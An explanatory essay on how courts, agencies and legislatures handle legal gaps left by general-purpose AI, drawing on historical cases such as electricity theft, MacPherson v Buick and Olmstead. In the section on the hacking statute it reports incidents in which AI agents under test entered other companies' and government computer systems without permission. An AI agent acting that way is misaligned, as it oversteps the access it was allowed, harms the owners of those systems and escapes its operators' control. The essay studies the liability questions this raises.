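# How legal systems fill the gaps when general-purpose AI outruns existing rules

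## What a legal gap is and who can fill it

New technologies often make things possible that lawmakers did not foresee. A court, a government agency or a legislature then has to decide which rule applies, and each does so differently. The problem is much older than AI. In the 1890s, German prosecutors brought theft charges against people who tapped electric current. The criminal code defined theft as the taking of a "thing", and the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, held that electric current was not one, so tapping it was not theft. On 9 April 1900 the legislature created a separate offence for it. German courts were still convicting several hundred people a year under that offence when *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons?* (Brodowski, 2010) examined whether it also covers charging a phone at work.

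Courts elsewhere treated much the same conduct as theft. In 1911 the Philippine Supreme Court held that a customer who used a "jumper" to run current past his meter was guilty of larceny. The Dutch Supreme Court decided in 1921 that a person can steal electricity, according to *All your loot are belong to us*, a TechnoLlama blog post on the theft of virtual goods, which says the test under Dutch law is whether the item has economic value. Some German scholars now think the Reichsgericht could have reached the same result, since electrons are matter. Brodowski disagrees because the offender takes the use of the energy, and the tiny displacements of the electrons largely cancel out. Whether the act counted as theft therefore depended on the wording of each country's law and on how far judges were willing to stretch it.

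A legal gap is a situation that no existing rule clearly covers, or that a rule covers in a way that defeats its purpose. The German electricity cases are gaps of the first kind. A speed limit applied to a self-driving car, an example from *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021), can be a gap of the second kind. If lawmakers set the limit because human drivers react slowly, it may hold back the car for no good reason. If they set it to save fuel, it makes as much sense for the car as for a human driver. The paper itself uses "gap" more narrowly, for cases where there may be no governing law at all, and treats a mismatch between a rule and its purpose as a separate kind of uncertainty.

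They also warn against seeing gaps everywhere. Most existing law applies to most new technologies most of the time. For example, the inventor of an entirely new device must still obey commercial law when selling it, and is still liable for hitting someone with it. A gap also doesn't prove that lawmakers were careless. US federal gun law requires a license to make firearms for sale but not for personal use. This exemption was sensible while few people could build a working gun at home, but it became a gap when 3D printers made doing so easy.

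### Courts, agencies and legislatures

A court acts only when someone brings it a dispute, and it has to decide that dispute even where no rule fits well. It relies heavily on precedent, meaning earlier decisions that later courts must follow or take into account. Judges extend precedents to new technologies by analogy. They apply the rule from a settled case to a new one because the two cases share the feature that justifies the rule.

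Judges can also rework a doctrine that no longer suits the times, without new legislation. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) gives the example of the railways. Contract law had looked for actual agreement between the parties, which was awkward for companies that wanted to limit their liability to large numbers of passengers. Under the test adopted in *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), a company's terms could bind customers who did not know of them, as long as the company had given reasonable notice.

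Judges have much less room in criminal law, because people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. German criminal courts may not extend an offence by analogy, and the electricity cases are the standard example. American judges have reached similar results. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had moved a stolen airplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The statute punished the transport of stolen motor vehicles, which it defined to include "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An airplane is self-propelled and needs no rails, but the Court held that the act did not apply to aircraft.

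Even outside criminal law, a court has limited powers. It usually rules after the harm has happened, on the evidence the parties chose to present, and it cannot set up a licensing system or hire inspectors. American judges have more freedom with the common law, the rules that courts themselves developed, than with the text of a statute.

Unlike a court, an agency can act without waiting for a lawsuit, but only within the powers a legislature has delegated to it. Its main instrument is rulemaking, the procedure by which it makes binding rules. In the United States this usually means publishing a draft, taking comments from the public and responding to them. An agency employs specialists and can revise its rules as the technology changes, but its expertise is also limited. Crootof and Ard point out that the US road safety regulator knows a great deal about road safety without being an expert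 on robots.

Agencies also write soft law, as do companies, professional bodies and international organisations. Soft law includes codes, standards, guidelines and pledges that set expectations but can't be directly enforced in court. It is quick to produce but easy to ignore because it requires neither a delegated power nor a majority vote.

By majority vote, a legislature can do nearly anything the constitution allows, such as create an offence, found an agency, or tax or prohibit an activity. It can also impose a moratorium, which suspends an activity until a stated time or until a stated condition is met. In a federal country such as the United States, the national legislature can also use preemption, which displaces state law with federal law. Preemption can fill a gap for the whole country with a single rule, but it can also create a gap if Congress sets state rules aside without replacing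 them.

Legislatures tend to lack time and detailed knowledge. Louise Brown, the first child conceived through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Britain in 1978, when no law prohibited or expressly authorised the technique. The government set up a committee under Mary Warnock to advise on assisted conception and embryo research, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, twelve years after Brown's birth. The Act created a complete framework, with ground rules for clinics and licences for research, of a kind that no court could have built from precedent.

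Statutes also become outdated. In 2009 a German labour court dealt with the case of an employee dismissed for charging a phone at work, using electricity worth about 0.00014 euros. The employer withdrew the dismissal, but lawyers still had to ask whether the employee had committed an offence that the legislature created for people who tapped power lines. Brodowski thinks that most such cases don't fall under that offence.

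### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, finds the image of law losing a race against technology in writing about railways, IVF, computers and the internet. She considers the image misleading because it treats legal and technological progress as if they could be measured on a single scale. When an invention makes new conduct possible, she argues, the law may have no rule for that conduct, or its existing rules may be unclear, badly aimed or obsolete. Other inventions, such as the electric can opener, require no change in the law.

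Crootof and Ard go further in their 2026 coursebook, *Technology Law*. They argue that the legal system absorbs most innovations with little difficulty, but that scholars who study only radically new technologies see only the cases where law falls short and conclude that it always does. This is a fair correction, but the hard cases remain hard. How much a delay matters depends on how far the technology moves in the meantime. Twelve years was a long wait for an IVF statute, but clinics in 1990 were still doing recognisably what Steptoe and Edwards, the pioneers of the technique, had done in 1978. As of December 2026, general-purpose language models are less than twelve years old.

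Besides speed, lawmakers face the Collingridge dilemma, named for David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but its effects are hard to predict because few people use it and its design is not yet settled. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his summary of this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Once the technology is widely used, its effects are plain, but businesses have invested in it, customers depend on it, and both will resist restrictions. Collingridge wrote that change is by then expensive and slow.

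The same post treats the dilemma as roughly a restatement of the pacing problem. The two are related but need different remedies. A legislature that could pass a statute overnight would solve the pacing problem but still face the Collingridge dilemma, because in a technology's early years it would not know what the statute should contain.

Societies can often manage the dilemma, even though they lack knowledge early in a technology's development and power later. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but often manageable. Regulators did best where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism. For example, the chemistry of a factory's emissions may be easy to understand even when the industrial process is new and hard to understand. Control did come,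 but late, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

Nuclear power is a more surprising success, because Collingridge regarded it as the clearest example of his dilemma. The United States has had one large-scale failure of a commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, which is projected to cause no radiation deaths. The article attributes this good record to favourable conditions for control, since the danger is concentrated in a few plants with competent operators and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

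It also lists the kinds of risk that regulators have handled badly: those with newly discovered causes, those that depend heavily on how people and institutions respond to an innovation, and those that come from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits the last description fairly well. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, shares one favourable feature with nuclear power, which is that only a few companies can build it. But their models end up in a very large number of products.

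### General-purpose and task-specific AI

Task-specific AI does a single job, such as scoring loan applicants. Its developers train it on past cases with known outcomes, like loans that borrowers did or did not repay, to predict the outcomes of new ones. General-purpose AI is a model that can do many tasks and be built into many products. Developers first train a language model of this kind to fill in missing words across huge amounts of text. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of language, which it can then use for tasks nobody trained it to do. A company can adapt the finished model through fine-tuning, a further round of training, without knowing how the original developer made it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on other computer systems.

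Most rules that affect AI were designed for task-specific systems. Before ChatGPT's release in 2022, regulators dealt with AI sector by sector, under the laws on employment, credit, housing and public benefits. This worked well enough because each system had one purpose, so it was clear which law applied and which agency was in charge. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe four differences between general-purpose and task-specific AI that upset this arrangement.

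A general-purpose model makes a poor target for regulation because its uses raise such different worries. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all help someone make a decision about a person, so they raise similar worries about fairness and transparency, and one set of safeguards can cover them. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, draft contracts and produce computer code, where the worries are content unsuitable for children, invented citations and security flaws. These uses share only technical facts about the model, such as its size or the computation used to train it.

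A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), above which a legal duty applies. It is appealing because it is easy to measure, but Wang and colleagues consider it a weak stand-in for danger. It can miss a misinformation bot that took little computing power to train and catch a harmless climate model that took a lot.

Testing is also harder. The developer of a credit model can set aside some past loans, run the model on them and count the errors, and an outside auditor with the same data should get the same figures. A general-purpose model has no single task to score, so evaluators use collections of test questions. The results are only a limited guide to how the model performs in real work, partly because its behaviour changes with the wording of a request and with later fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues criticise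 California's S.B. 1047 on this ground. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm, when they could not yet know how others would use it.

General-purpose AI also raises legal questions that were marginal or absent before. It can write libels, imitate a singer's voice, produce text that closely resembles a novel or explain how to make a chemical weapon, none of which a credit model does. Copyright law and weapons control each have their own doctrines, experts and attitudes to risk, and an agency that supervises lenders has no particular competence in either.

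The last difference concerns responsibility. The developer and the user of a task-specific system often design it together, and both know what it is for. With a general-purpose model, one company trains it, another fine-tunes it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth uses the product. Under US product liability law, a component supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in fitting it into the larger product. This doctrine depends on a court being able to tell the component from the larger product. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a court would have to work out, at considerable expense, who altered what and which alteration led to the harm. Some statutes address part of this problem. Under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a system takes on the legal duties of its provider.

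Wang and colleagues still recommend that regulators generally target applications and their consequences, and turn to technical properties of the model only when use-based rules are impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the costs. This advice is persuasive for a biased hiring tool, where there is an identifiable employer, an injured applicant and an existing law. It is less helpful for an agent that can do harm in any sector, or for AI assistance with a weapon, where a rule about use may take effect only after the damage is done.

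In *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, Liu, Maas and colleagues see a different weakness in regulating AI one use at a time. Lawmakers who respond to each application as it makes headlines keep reacting to new applications and neglect the problems they share. Their example is the first wave of laws on deepfakes, realistic fabricated images and recordings made with AI. In 2019 Virginia banned their use in non-consensual pornography, and California and China soon followed with their own bans. The debate behind these laws centred on faked images and video, but Liu and colleagues warned at the time that political propagandists might find more use for machine-written text.

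## Working out what kind of gap there is

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had entered other companies' computer systems without permission. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, found similar incidents and disclosed them at the end of the month.

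A person who did what the AI agent did would almost certainly face criminal charges. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would produce something like an indictment containing a confession. Yet when Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, asked former officials, members of Congress and lawyers which law applied, some pointed to the federal hacking statute and others to consumer protection law, private lawsuits, state regulators or legislation that does not exist yet.

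People who say "the law has a gap" can mean different things, and each calls for a different remedy. When it is unclear whether a rule applies, a court can decide. But if a rule clearly applies to the wrong people, a judge can do much less, and someone has to amend it.

### Sorting the problem

Crootof and Ard distinguish three kinds of legal uncertainty, which make a useful checklist. Application uncertainty is doubt about whether and how existing law applies. There may be no rule, or several that overlap. Normative uncertainty arises when the law applies but arguably fails to achieve its aim. The rule may be underinclusive, missing conduct that its purpose covers, or overinclusive, catching conduct that its purpose does not. Its aim may also have changed since lawmakers wrote it. Institutional uncertainty is doubt about which body has the authority, competence and legitimacy to apply or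 update the law.

Bennett Moses finds four reasons people give for wanting the law changed. One is a need for special laws to restrict or encourage a new activity. Nineteenth-century railways, for instance, endangered workers and nearby towns, but governments also subsidised them. Another is uncertainty. She considers the law uncertain if lawyers are far from agreeing on the legal consequences of known conduct, or if there are powerful legal arguments for more than one answer. Doubt about what happened, or about whether a case will settle, is a different problem. The law was uncertain in her sense when businesses moved their records onto computers. Everyone understood what the businesses were doing, but lawyers could not say whether stored data counted as "writing" under statutes that required certain contracts to be in writing. The other two reasons are that rules cover too much or too little,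 and that rules are obsolete because they rest on a premise that no longer holds.

The two schemes fit together fairly well. Bennett Moses's uncertainty is the same as application uncertainty. Her over- and underinclusive rules are normative problems, and so are her obsolete ones, since a rule whose premise no longer holds can't serve its purpose. The need for special laws falls partly under each heading. Usually no existing rule covers the new activity, but someone also has to judge that a rule should, and reading the existing statutes can't settle that.

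None of her four types concerns authority. She turns later to agencies, courts and law reform bodies, the institutions that have to keep a legal system fair as technology changes. Crootof and Ard are right to make authority part of the diagnosis, because a rule can be clear and well targeted even when nobody has the power to enforce it.

### Whether the gap is real

Some lawyers doubt that new technologies create many gaps. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a US appeals court judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that their subject was no more needed than "the law of the horse". Plenty of cases deal with horse sales, people kicked by horses or veterinary care for horses. He argued that a course collecting these cases would teach students little, because the principles that decide them come from contract, tort and property. He thought students should learn those principles and then apply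 them to computers.

Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard, replied in a 1999 article that took its title from Easterbrook's phrase. He argued that law, social norms, prices and the physical environment all shape people's behaviour, and that online the environment consists of software. A ban on selling pornography to children, for example, works reasonably well in a shop because the person at the till can usually see that a customer is a child. A website operator in the 1990s could not see this, so a ban with the same wording would either fail or put a heavy burden on adults. The rule had always depended on sellers being able to recognise children, which lawmakers had never needed to mention.

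Bennett Moses accepts much of Easterbrook's argument. She agrees that grouping cases merely because they involve technical objects is useless, and compares it to training for rural practice by reading only cases about horses. But she thinks inventions that make new conduct possible cause the same four types of problem. Crootof and Ard also refuse to treat any technology as exceptional. They say all technologies can produce all three kinds of uncertainty, and they disagree with the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who thinks robotics is exceptional and has argued for a federal robotics commission.

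Easterbrook's objection works well against the claim that AI needs its own version of every branch of law. It is much weaker when someone can name the rule that fails and the fact it relied on, as Lessig did. The July incidents are a clear example, because hacking law rested on the assumption that nearly every break-in had a person behind it who meant to break in.

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a fellow in AI governance at Arizona State University's law school, went through a sample of scholarly work on AI, both scientific and social-scientific, and identified fifty gaps that US regulation already has or may develop. He sorted them using an adapted version of Bennett Moses's typology. Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?* summarises his study.

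Twenty-one of the fifty gaps (42%) were uncertainties, where a new technology was hard to classify. For example, the US Defense Department defined autonomous weapons in 2012, but scholars and officials disagree about whether it already owns any. Thirteen gaps (26%) involved rules that covered too much or too little. Colorado's drunk-driving law, for instance, might treat a drunk person riding home in a fully self-driving car as an impaired driver. Another ten (20%) were obsolete rules, such as the 20% insurance discount that California requires for drivers with a safe record, which makes little sense once the car does the driving. Only six (12%) were new problems that called for tailored government action, such as certifying diagnostic software that keeps changing as it learns.

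Gutierrez concludes that few, if any, of these gaps require an overhaul of government, and that policymakers could deal with even the novel ones by adapting existing policies. His numbers don't quite support that conclusion. Obsolete and badly aimed rules make up 46% of his list, and they stay that way until a legislature or agency amends them. The count also weights a car insurance discount and an autonomous weapon equally, and it depends on which gaps academics had chosen to write about. His published examples are all task-specific systems, and he acknowledges that future applications "may tell a different story".

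### The hacking statute and the July incidents

A central provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, punishes "whoever" "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorization. "Whoever" includes corporations, so it could cover OpenAI or Anthropic. It does not cover AI agents themselves. In August 2026, a federal appeals court treated an AI shopping agent as a tool and not a person in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity.

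The main obstacle to prosecution is the statute's word "intentionally." According to the Justice Department's guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at either company told the agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider charging such a case under the current statute. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, describes this as the general consensus.

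The obvious comparison is with Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the internet in 1988. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled thousands of computers. A jury convicted him under the same Act, although he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991 because it read "intentionally" as applying to the access, not the damage. Morris had the required intent because he had written his program to get into computers on which he had no account.

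OpenAI's case differs from Morris's in what the people involved intended. OpenAI's staff meant to run a test and, on the published accounts, did not mean their agents to enter Hugging Face's systems at all. Masnick instead explains the contrast by pointing out that Morris wrote and released the worm himself, with nobody else involved. This helps to explain the Perplexity ruling, in which a customer had sent the agent shopping, but it helps less with the July incidents, where the company that built the agents had also set them to work.

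Elimu Kajunju, an attorney who works on AI governance, thinks this defence gets weaker with each incident. He told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its agents were capable of such a thing. By the end of September there had been several more disclosures, including one about Australian government systems. His argument would matter a good deal in a negligence suit, which depends on the care a company took. It matters less under this statute, because a company that knows an accident may happen again still does not intend it.

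By Bennett Moses's test, then, the Act is less uncertain than the public debate suggests, because most specialists expect that it does not cover these incidents. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be answerable under existing law. His warning seems right for crimes that require intent, but civil law is more open. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Ohm said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be a basis for accountability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations.

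Whether the Act still serves its purpose depends on how one reads that purpose. If it is to punish people who choose to break into computers, the Act works properly when it does not punish engineers who made no such choice. But if the Act is meant to keep intruders out, it is underinclusive, because the company has suffered an intrusion whether or not anyone chose it. Security researchers have long criticised the Act for the opposite fault, being too broad.

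Deleting the word "intentionally" would overcorrect. Anyone whose software accidentally accessed the wrong server could then face prosecution. So could people who test other companies' systems in good faith to find flaws, whom the Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting. Bailey also doubts that an amendment aimed at AI would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology neutral, applying the same way whatever tool the offender uses.

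A law written for agents would also have to define them. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. They object in particular to definitions based on how advanced a model is. Such a definition would be too broad because it would cover a leading model that only writes text and cannot act on anything. It would also be too narrow because it would miss an older model that can do real damage because it has permission to change a live database. They would rather regulate engineering decisions, such as which tools and data an agent can reach. This is sensible, but the law can't ignore capability altogether, because a more capable agent can do more with the same permissions.

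### Who has authority

The Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the hacking statute, but they would probably fail. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate AI developers if it classed unauthorized hacks by agents as an unfair or deceptive practice. State courts can hear tort claims, and some of the people Johnson interviewed would look to state regulators. None of these bodies has a clear mandate to supervise the testing of AI agents.

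The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm. It would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models (Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Another bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

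It is similarly unclear which private party should pay. The July incidents were about as simple as such cases can be, because one company had built the agents, run them and given them their task. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that the model's maker, the cloud provider, the business that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task are more often all different, and that open-source models make it even harder to divide responsibility among them.

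### The senators' proposal

Hawley, a Republican, used the 30 September hearing to argue that AI companies should answer for what their agents do. The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Operators, who put agents to work, would be liable for deploying one recklessly. Both the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

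Each part of the bill corresponds to a part of the diagnosis. The "should have known" standard removes the need to prove intent without making every accident a crime. The bill gives developers and operators separate duties, although cloud providers and companies that customise someone else's model could still dispute which duty is theirs. The enforcement clause names the officials in charge.

Others want to go further. Ohm asked Congress to let victims of agent attacks sue under the hacking statute, and to adopt strict liability for serious injuries and deaths, which would make a company pay even if it was careful. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft bill that would also hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide how much safety testing is enough, but a careful developer would have no legal advantage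 over a careless one after an accident.

The White House also says it wants AI companies to be liable, but it thinks existing law is sufficient. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules, so they disagree with Hawley largely about whether existing law falls short. Bessent's position is plausible for negligence suits, which courts could extend to AI agents without Congress. It is hard to defend for the hacking statute, because the word "intentionally" makes it difficult for courts to do the same.

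The choice of starting point also has political consequences. If the law stays permissive until someone proves that it has failed, the people harmed have to campaign for change, whereas a precautionary rule puts that burden on the companies that profit from the technology. Crootof and Ard argue that the size, concentration and political power of the two groups affect whether anyone ever corrects an early mistake. The victims of agent attacks so far include a software platform, government agencies and scattered private businesses, with little else in common. OpenAI says it held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in the weeks before the hearing.

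## How courts stretch an old rule to a new technology

Ohm's confidence in the common law rests on analogy, which judges have used to deal with new machines since the nineteenth century. The word "intentionally" in the hacking statute leaves judges little room for analogy, but they have much more in the law of accidents, property and privacy, where they have stretched rules made for stagecoaches, farmland and sealed letters to cover new technology.

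### The steps of a legal analogy

Edward Levi, a Chicago law dean who later became US Attorney General, described the method in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* as "reasoning by example". A judge notices a similarity between two cases, states the rule inherent in the earlier one, and applies it to the later one. *Analogical Reasoning* (Sunstein, 2021) describes the process in more detail. The judge compares a source case, which the law already treats in a certain way, with a new target case that shares some of its characteristics but not others. The judge then looks for a principle that explains the outcome of the source case. If the principle also covers the target case, the outcome should be the same.

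Sunstein considers finding the principle the hardest step. Any two cases have something in common, so a judge needs the reason for the earlier rule to decide which resemblance counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* gives the example of knives, which resemble guns if the dispute is about weapons and teaspoons if it is about cutlery. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed police to take DNA from people arrested for serious crimes using cheek swabs, and called the technique the "21st-century equivalent" of fingerprinting. The comparison is close if the point of fingerprinting is to identify a person, but weaker for anyone who worries that the same sample could also reveal relatives and inherited diseases.

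The judge must also decide how broadly to state the reason. In 1932 Britain's highest court held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A later court dealing with underwear or a lift needs to know which. In a 1996 article, Harvard law professor Scott Brewer proposed that the judge treat a candidate rule as a hypothesis, test it on other decided cases, and revise it if it gives results nobody could justify.

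Then the judge looks for differences that matter. If there are none, the rule extends to the new facts. If there is one, the judge can distinguish the earlier case by explaining why its rule should not apply. According to the Stanford entry, the judge's narrower version of the rule must keep every condition of the earlier one, add at least one more, and still support the result that the earlier court reached. A judge therefore cannot distinguish a binding precedent on a ground that implies it was wrong. When the new facts fall outside any earlier ruling, an analogy to a similar case has less force than a binding precedent. It is only a reason to decide the same way, and a closer resemblance makes it a stronger one.

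Statutes call for much the same reasoning, because their words have what the philosopher H.L.A. Hart called an open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but its wording does not settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart explained that the rule's makers wanted a quiet park but never had to decide how much quiet to give up for children's games, so someone has to make that choice for the first time when the toy car appears.

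Some legal theorists conclude that judges use analogy to disguise lawmaking, first choosing the outcome they prefer and then finding a resemblance to support it. Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, reply that a lawyer's sense of similarity comes from training and experience, so legal categories constrain it even before anyone states a principle. This is probably true of routine cases, but it is less reassuring when two experienced judges read the same precedents and reach opposite results, as happened in the best-known American example.

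### Cars and the stagecoach precedents

In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), a mail-coach driver whose coach had broken down and overturned sued the contractor who had promised the Postmaster-General to keep it in repair. The English court rejected the claim because the driver was not a party to that contract. Lord Abinger, the presiding judge, feared that otherwise every passenger and passer-by could sue too. American courts took the case to mean that a careless manufacturer was liable only to the direct buyer, a limit known as privity of contract.

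New York made an exception ten years later. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a medicine dealer sold a druggist a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, labelled as dandelion extract. The court allowed a patient who took it to recover from the dealer, although she had bought nothing from him, because the mistake had put human life in imminent danger. It also remarked that the builder of a badly made wagon would owe nothing to a stranger who hired it.

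The exception grew unevenly, case by case. In 1882 New York's highest court applied it to a ninety-foot scaffold, whose builder knew that a painter's workmen would stand on it. The court later applied it to bottles of fizzy water and to a restaurant coffee urn that exploded. It refused claims over a saw's balance wheel and a steam boiler.

Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed while he was in it because one of its wheels was made of defective wood. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company without inspecting it. Buick argued that the poison exception covered only things meant to injure or destroy. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Cardozo (1916) answered that courts had already allowed claims over a scaffold and a coffee urn, which are not meant to do either. He reasoned that in all the successful claims, the maker could foresee danger to people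 other than the buyer. He held that a manufacturer must take care if a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when badly made, and if the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

The car met both conditions. Buick had designed it to travel at fifty miles an hour, so a weak wheel was almost certain to hurt someone. It had three seats, and the dealer who bought it meant to resell it. Under the old rule, Buick would have owed a duty only to the dealer, the one person almost sure not to drive the car. Cardozo wrote that "precedents drawn from the days of travel by stage coach" no longer suited the way people travelled.

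Chief Judge Willard Bartlett read largely the same cases and dissented. He pointed out that the car had been going only eight miles an hour, that a rotten wheel at that speed was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage, and that the law gave the carriage passenger no claim. If the stagecoach rules were out of date, he thought the legislature should change them. Bartlett's comparison had some merit, since Cardozo's two conditions would also fit many carriages. The court was partly using the car to correct a rule that was already weak before cars existed.

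Cardozo himself described the decision as an application of settled principle. Van Detta (2026) argues in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* that this modesty caused trouble later. He finds that New York's intermediate appeal courts, which had to apply the ruling to other products, often slowed its spread, partly because Cardozo had put his most important point in the middle of a dense paragraph. Courts elsewhere were free to ignore the ruling. A federal appeals court had ruled for Cadillac on very similar facts only a year earlier, and Massachusetts did not abandon the privity rule until 1946. Even Cardozo did not apply the same reasoning to landlords in a 1931 decision, which New York's highest court overruled in 1976.

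Seventy-four years passed between *Winterbottom* and *MacPherson*. Cardozo also left open whether an injured driver could sue the company that made the wheel. He thought a parts supplier's carelessness might be too remote from the accident, since the carmaker would also have to fail to inspect the part. Courts now face a version of this question when one company supplies an AI model for another company's product.

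### Aircraft and the ownership of the sky

An old common-law maxim held that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. The rule worked well enough for overhanging branches and a neighbour's eaves. Applied literally to aircraft, it would have made every flight a series of trespasses, and the owner of each field on the route might have had a claim.

Congress acted before the Supreme Court, passing the Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight. The Act gave the public a right to fly through navigable airspace above minimum safe altitudes, but it did not settle what a landowner could claim when planes flew lower.

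Thomas Causby raised chickens next to an airfield near Greensboro, North Carolina. During the Second World War, military planes coming in to land passed about 67 feet above his house. As many as ten chickens a day flew into the walls in fright and died, and the family had to give up the business. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), they argued that the government had taken their property and owed them compensation under the Constitution.

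The government replied that its planes were using public airspace and had taken nothing. Justice William O. Douglas, writing for the majority, said the maxim "has no place in the modern world". But he kept part of the old rule, because a landowner needs control of the air close to the ground to put up buildings, plant trees or even run fences. A landowner therefore owns at least as much of the space above the land as he can occupy or use in connection with it. Low and frequent flights that directly interfere with that use can amount to a taking.

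Douglas's closest comparison was an elevated railway. If the government had built one over the farm at the height of the planes, with no supports touching the soil, it would have had to pay. A flight path used day after day had much the same effect on the family below. Planes at cruising altitude had no such effect, so the Court could drop the maxim for airlines and still protect farmers as the maxim was meant to.

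The decision came 43 years after the first powered flight. By then, the Court could rely on Congress for the most disruptive part of the change. A judge declaring the upper air a public highway in 1910 would have had to guess, with no statute and few aircraft to go by. The Court did not fix the height at which private airspace ends, so later courts had to work that out from the facts of each case.

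### From wiretaps to phone location

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. When it was ratified in 1791, officers had to enter a house to search it, but by the 1920s police could listen to conversations inside a house without going near it.

Federal agents tapped phone lines for months to gather evidence against Roy Olmstead, who ran a large liquor-smuggling business in Seattle during Prohibition. They attached the taps in the basement of his office building and in the streets near the suspects' homes. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the agents had not conducted a search. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that they had only listened, without seizing any object or entering a home or office.

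The Court had a better source case available. Fifty years earlier, it had held that officials need a warrant to open a sealed letter in the mail, even though the sender has handed it to the post office. Taft set that case aside because the government itself carried the mail and had undertaken to protect it. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting, saw no real difference between a sealed letter and a private telephone call. He thought a wiretap was, if anything, worse, because it exposed the people at both ends of the line and everyone else who called them.

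Taft and Brandeis disagreed about why the old rule existed. Taft thought it protected walls and objects, which left the telephone outside it, while Brandeis thought it protected private communication, which made the letter the obvious comparison. Taft's reading later led the Court to treat the same loss of privacy differently depending on how police listened. In 1942 the Court allowed agents to listen through a wall with a device pressed against it, but in 1961 it found a violation where police had pushed a microphone spike into a wall until it touched a heating duct.

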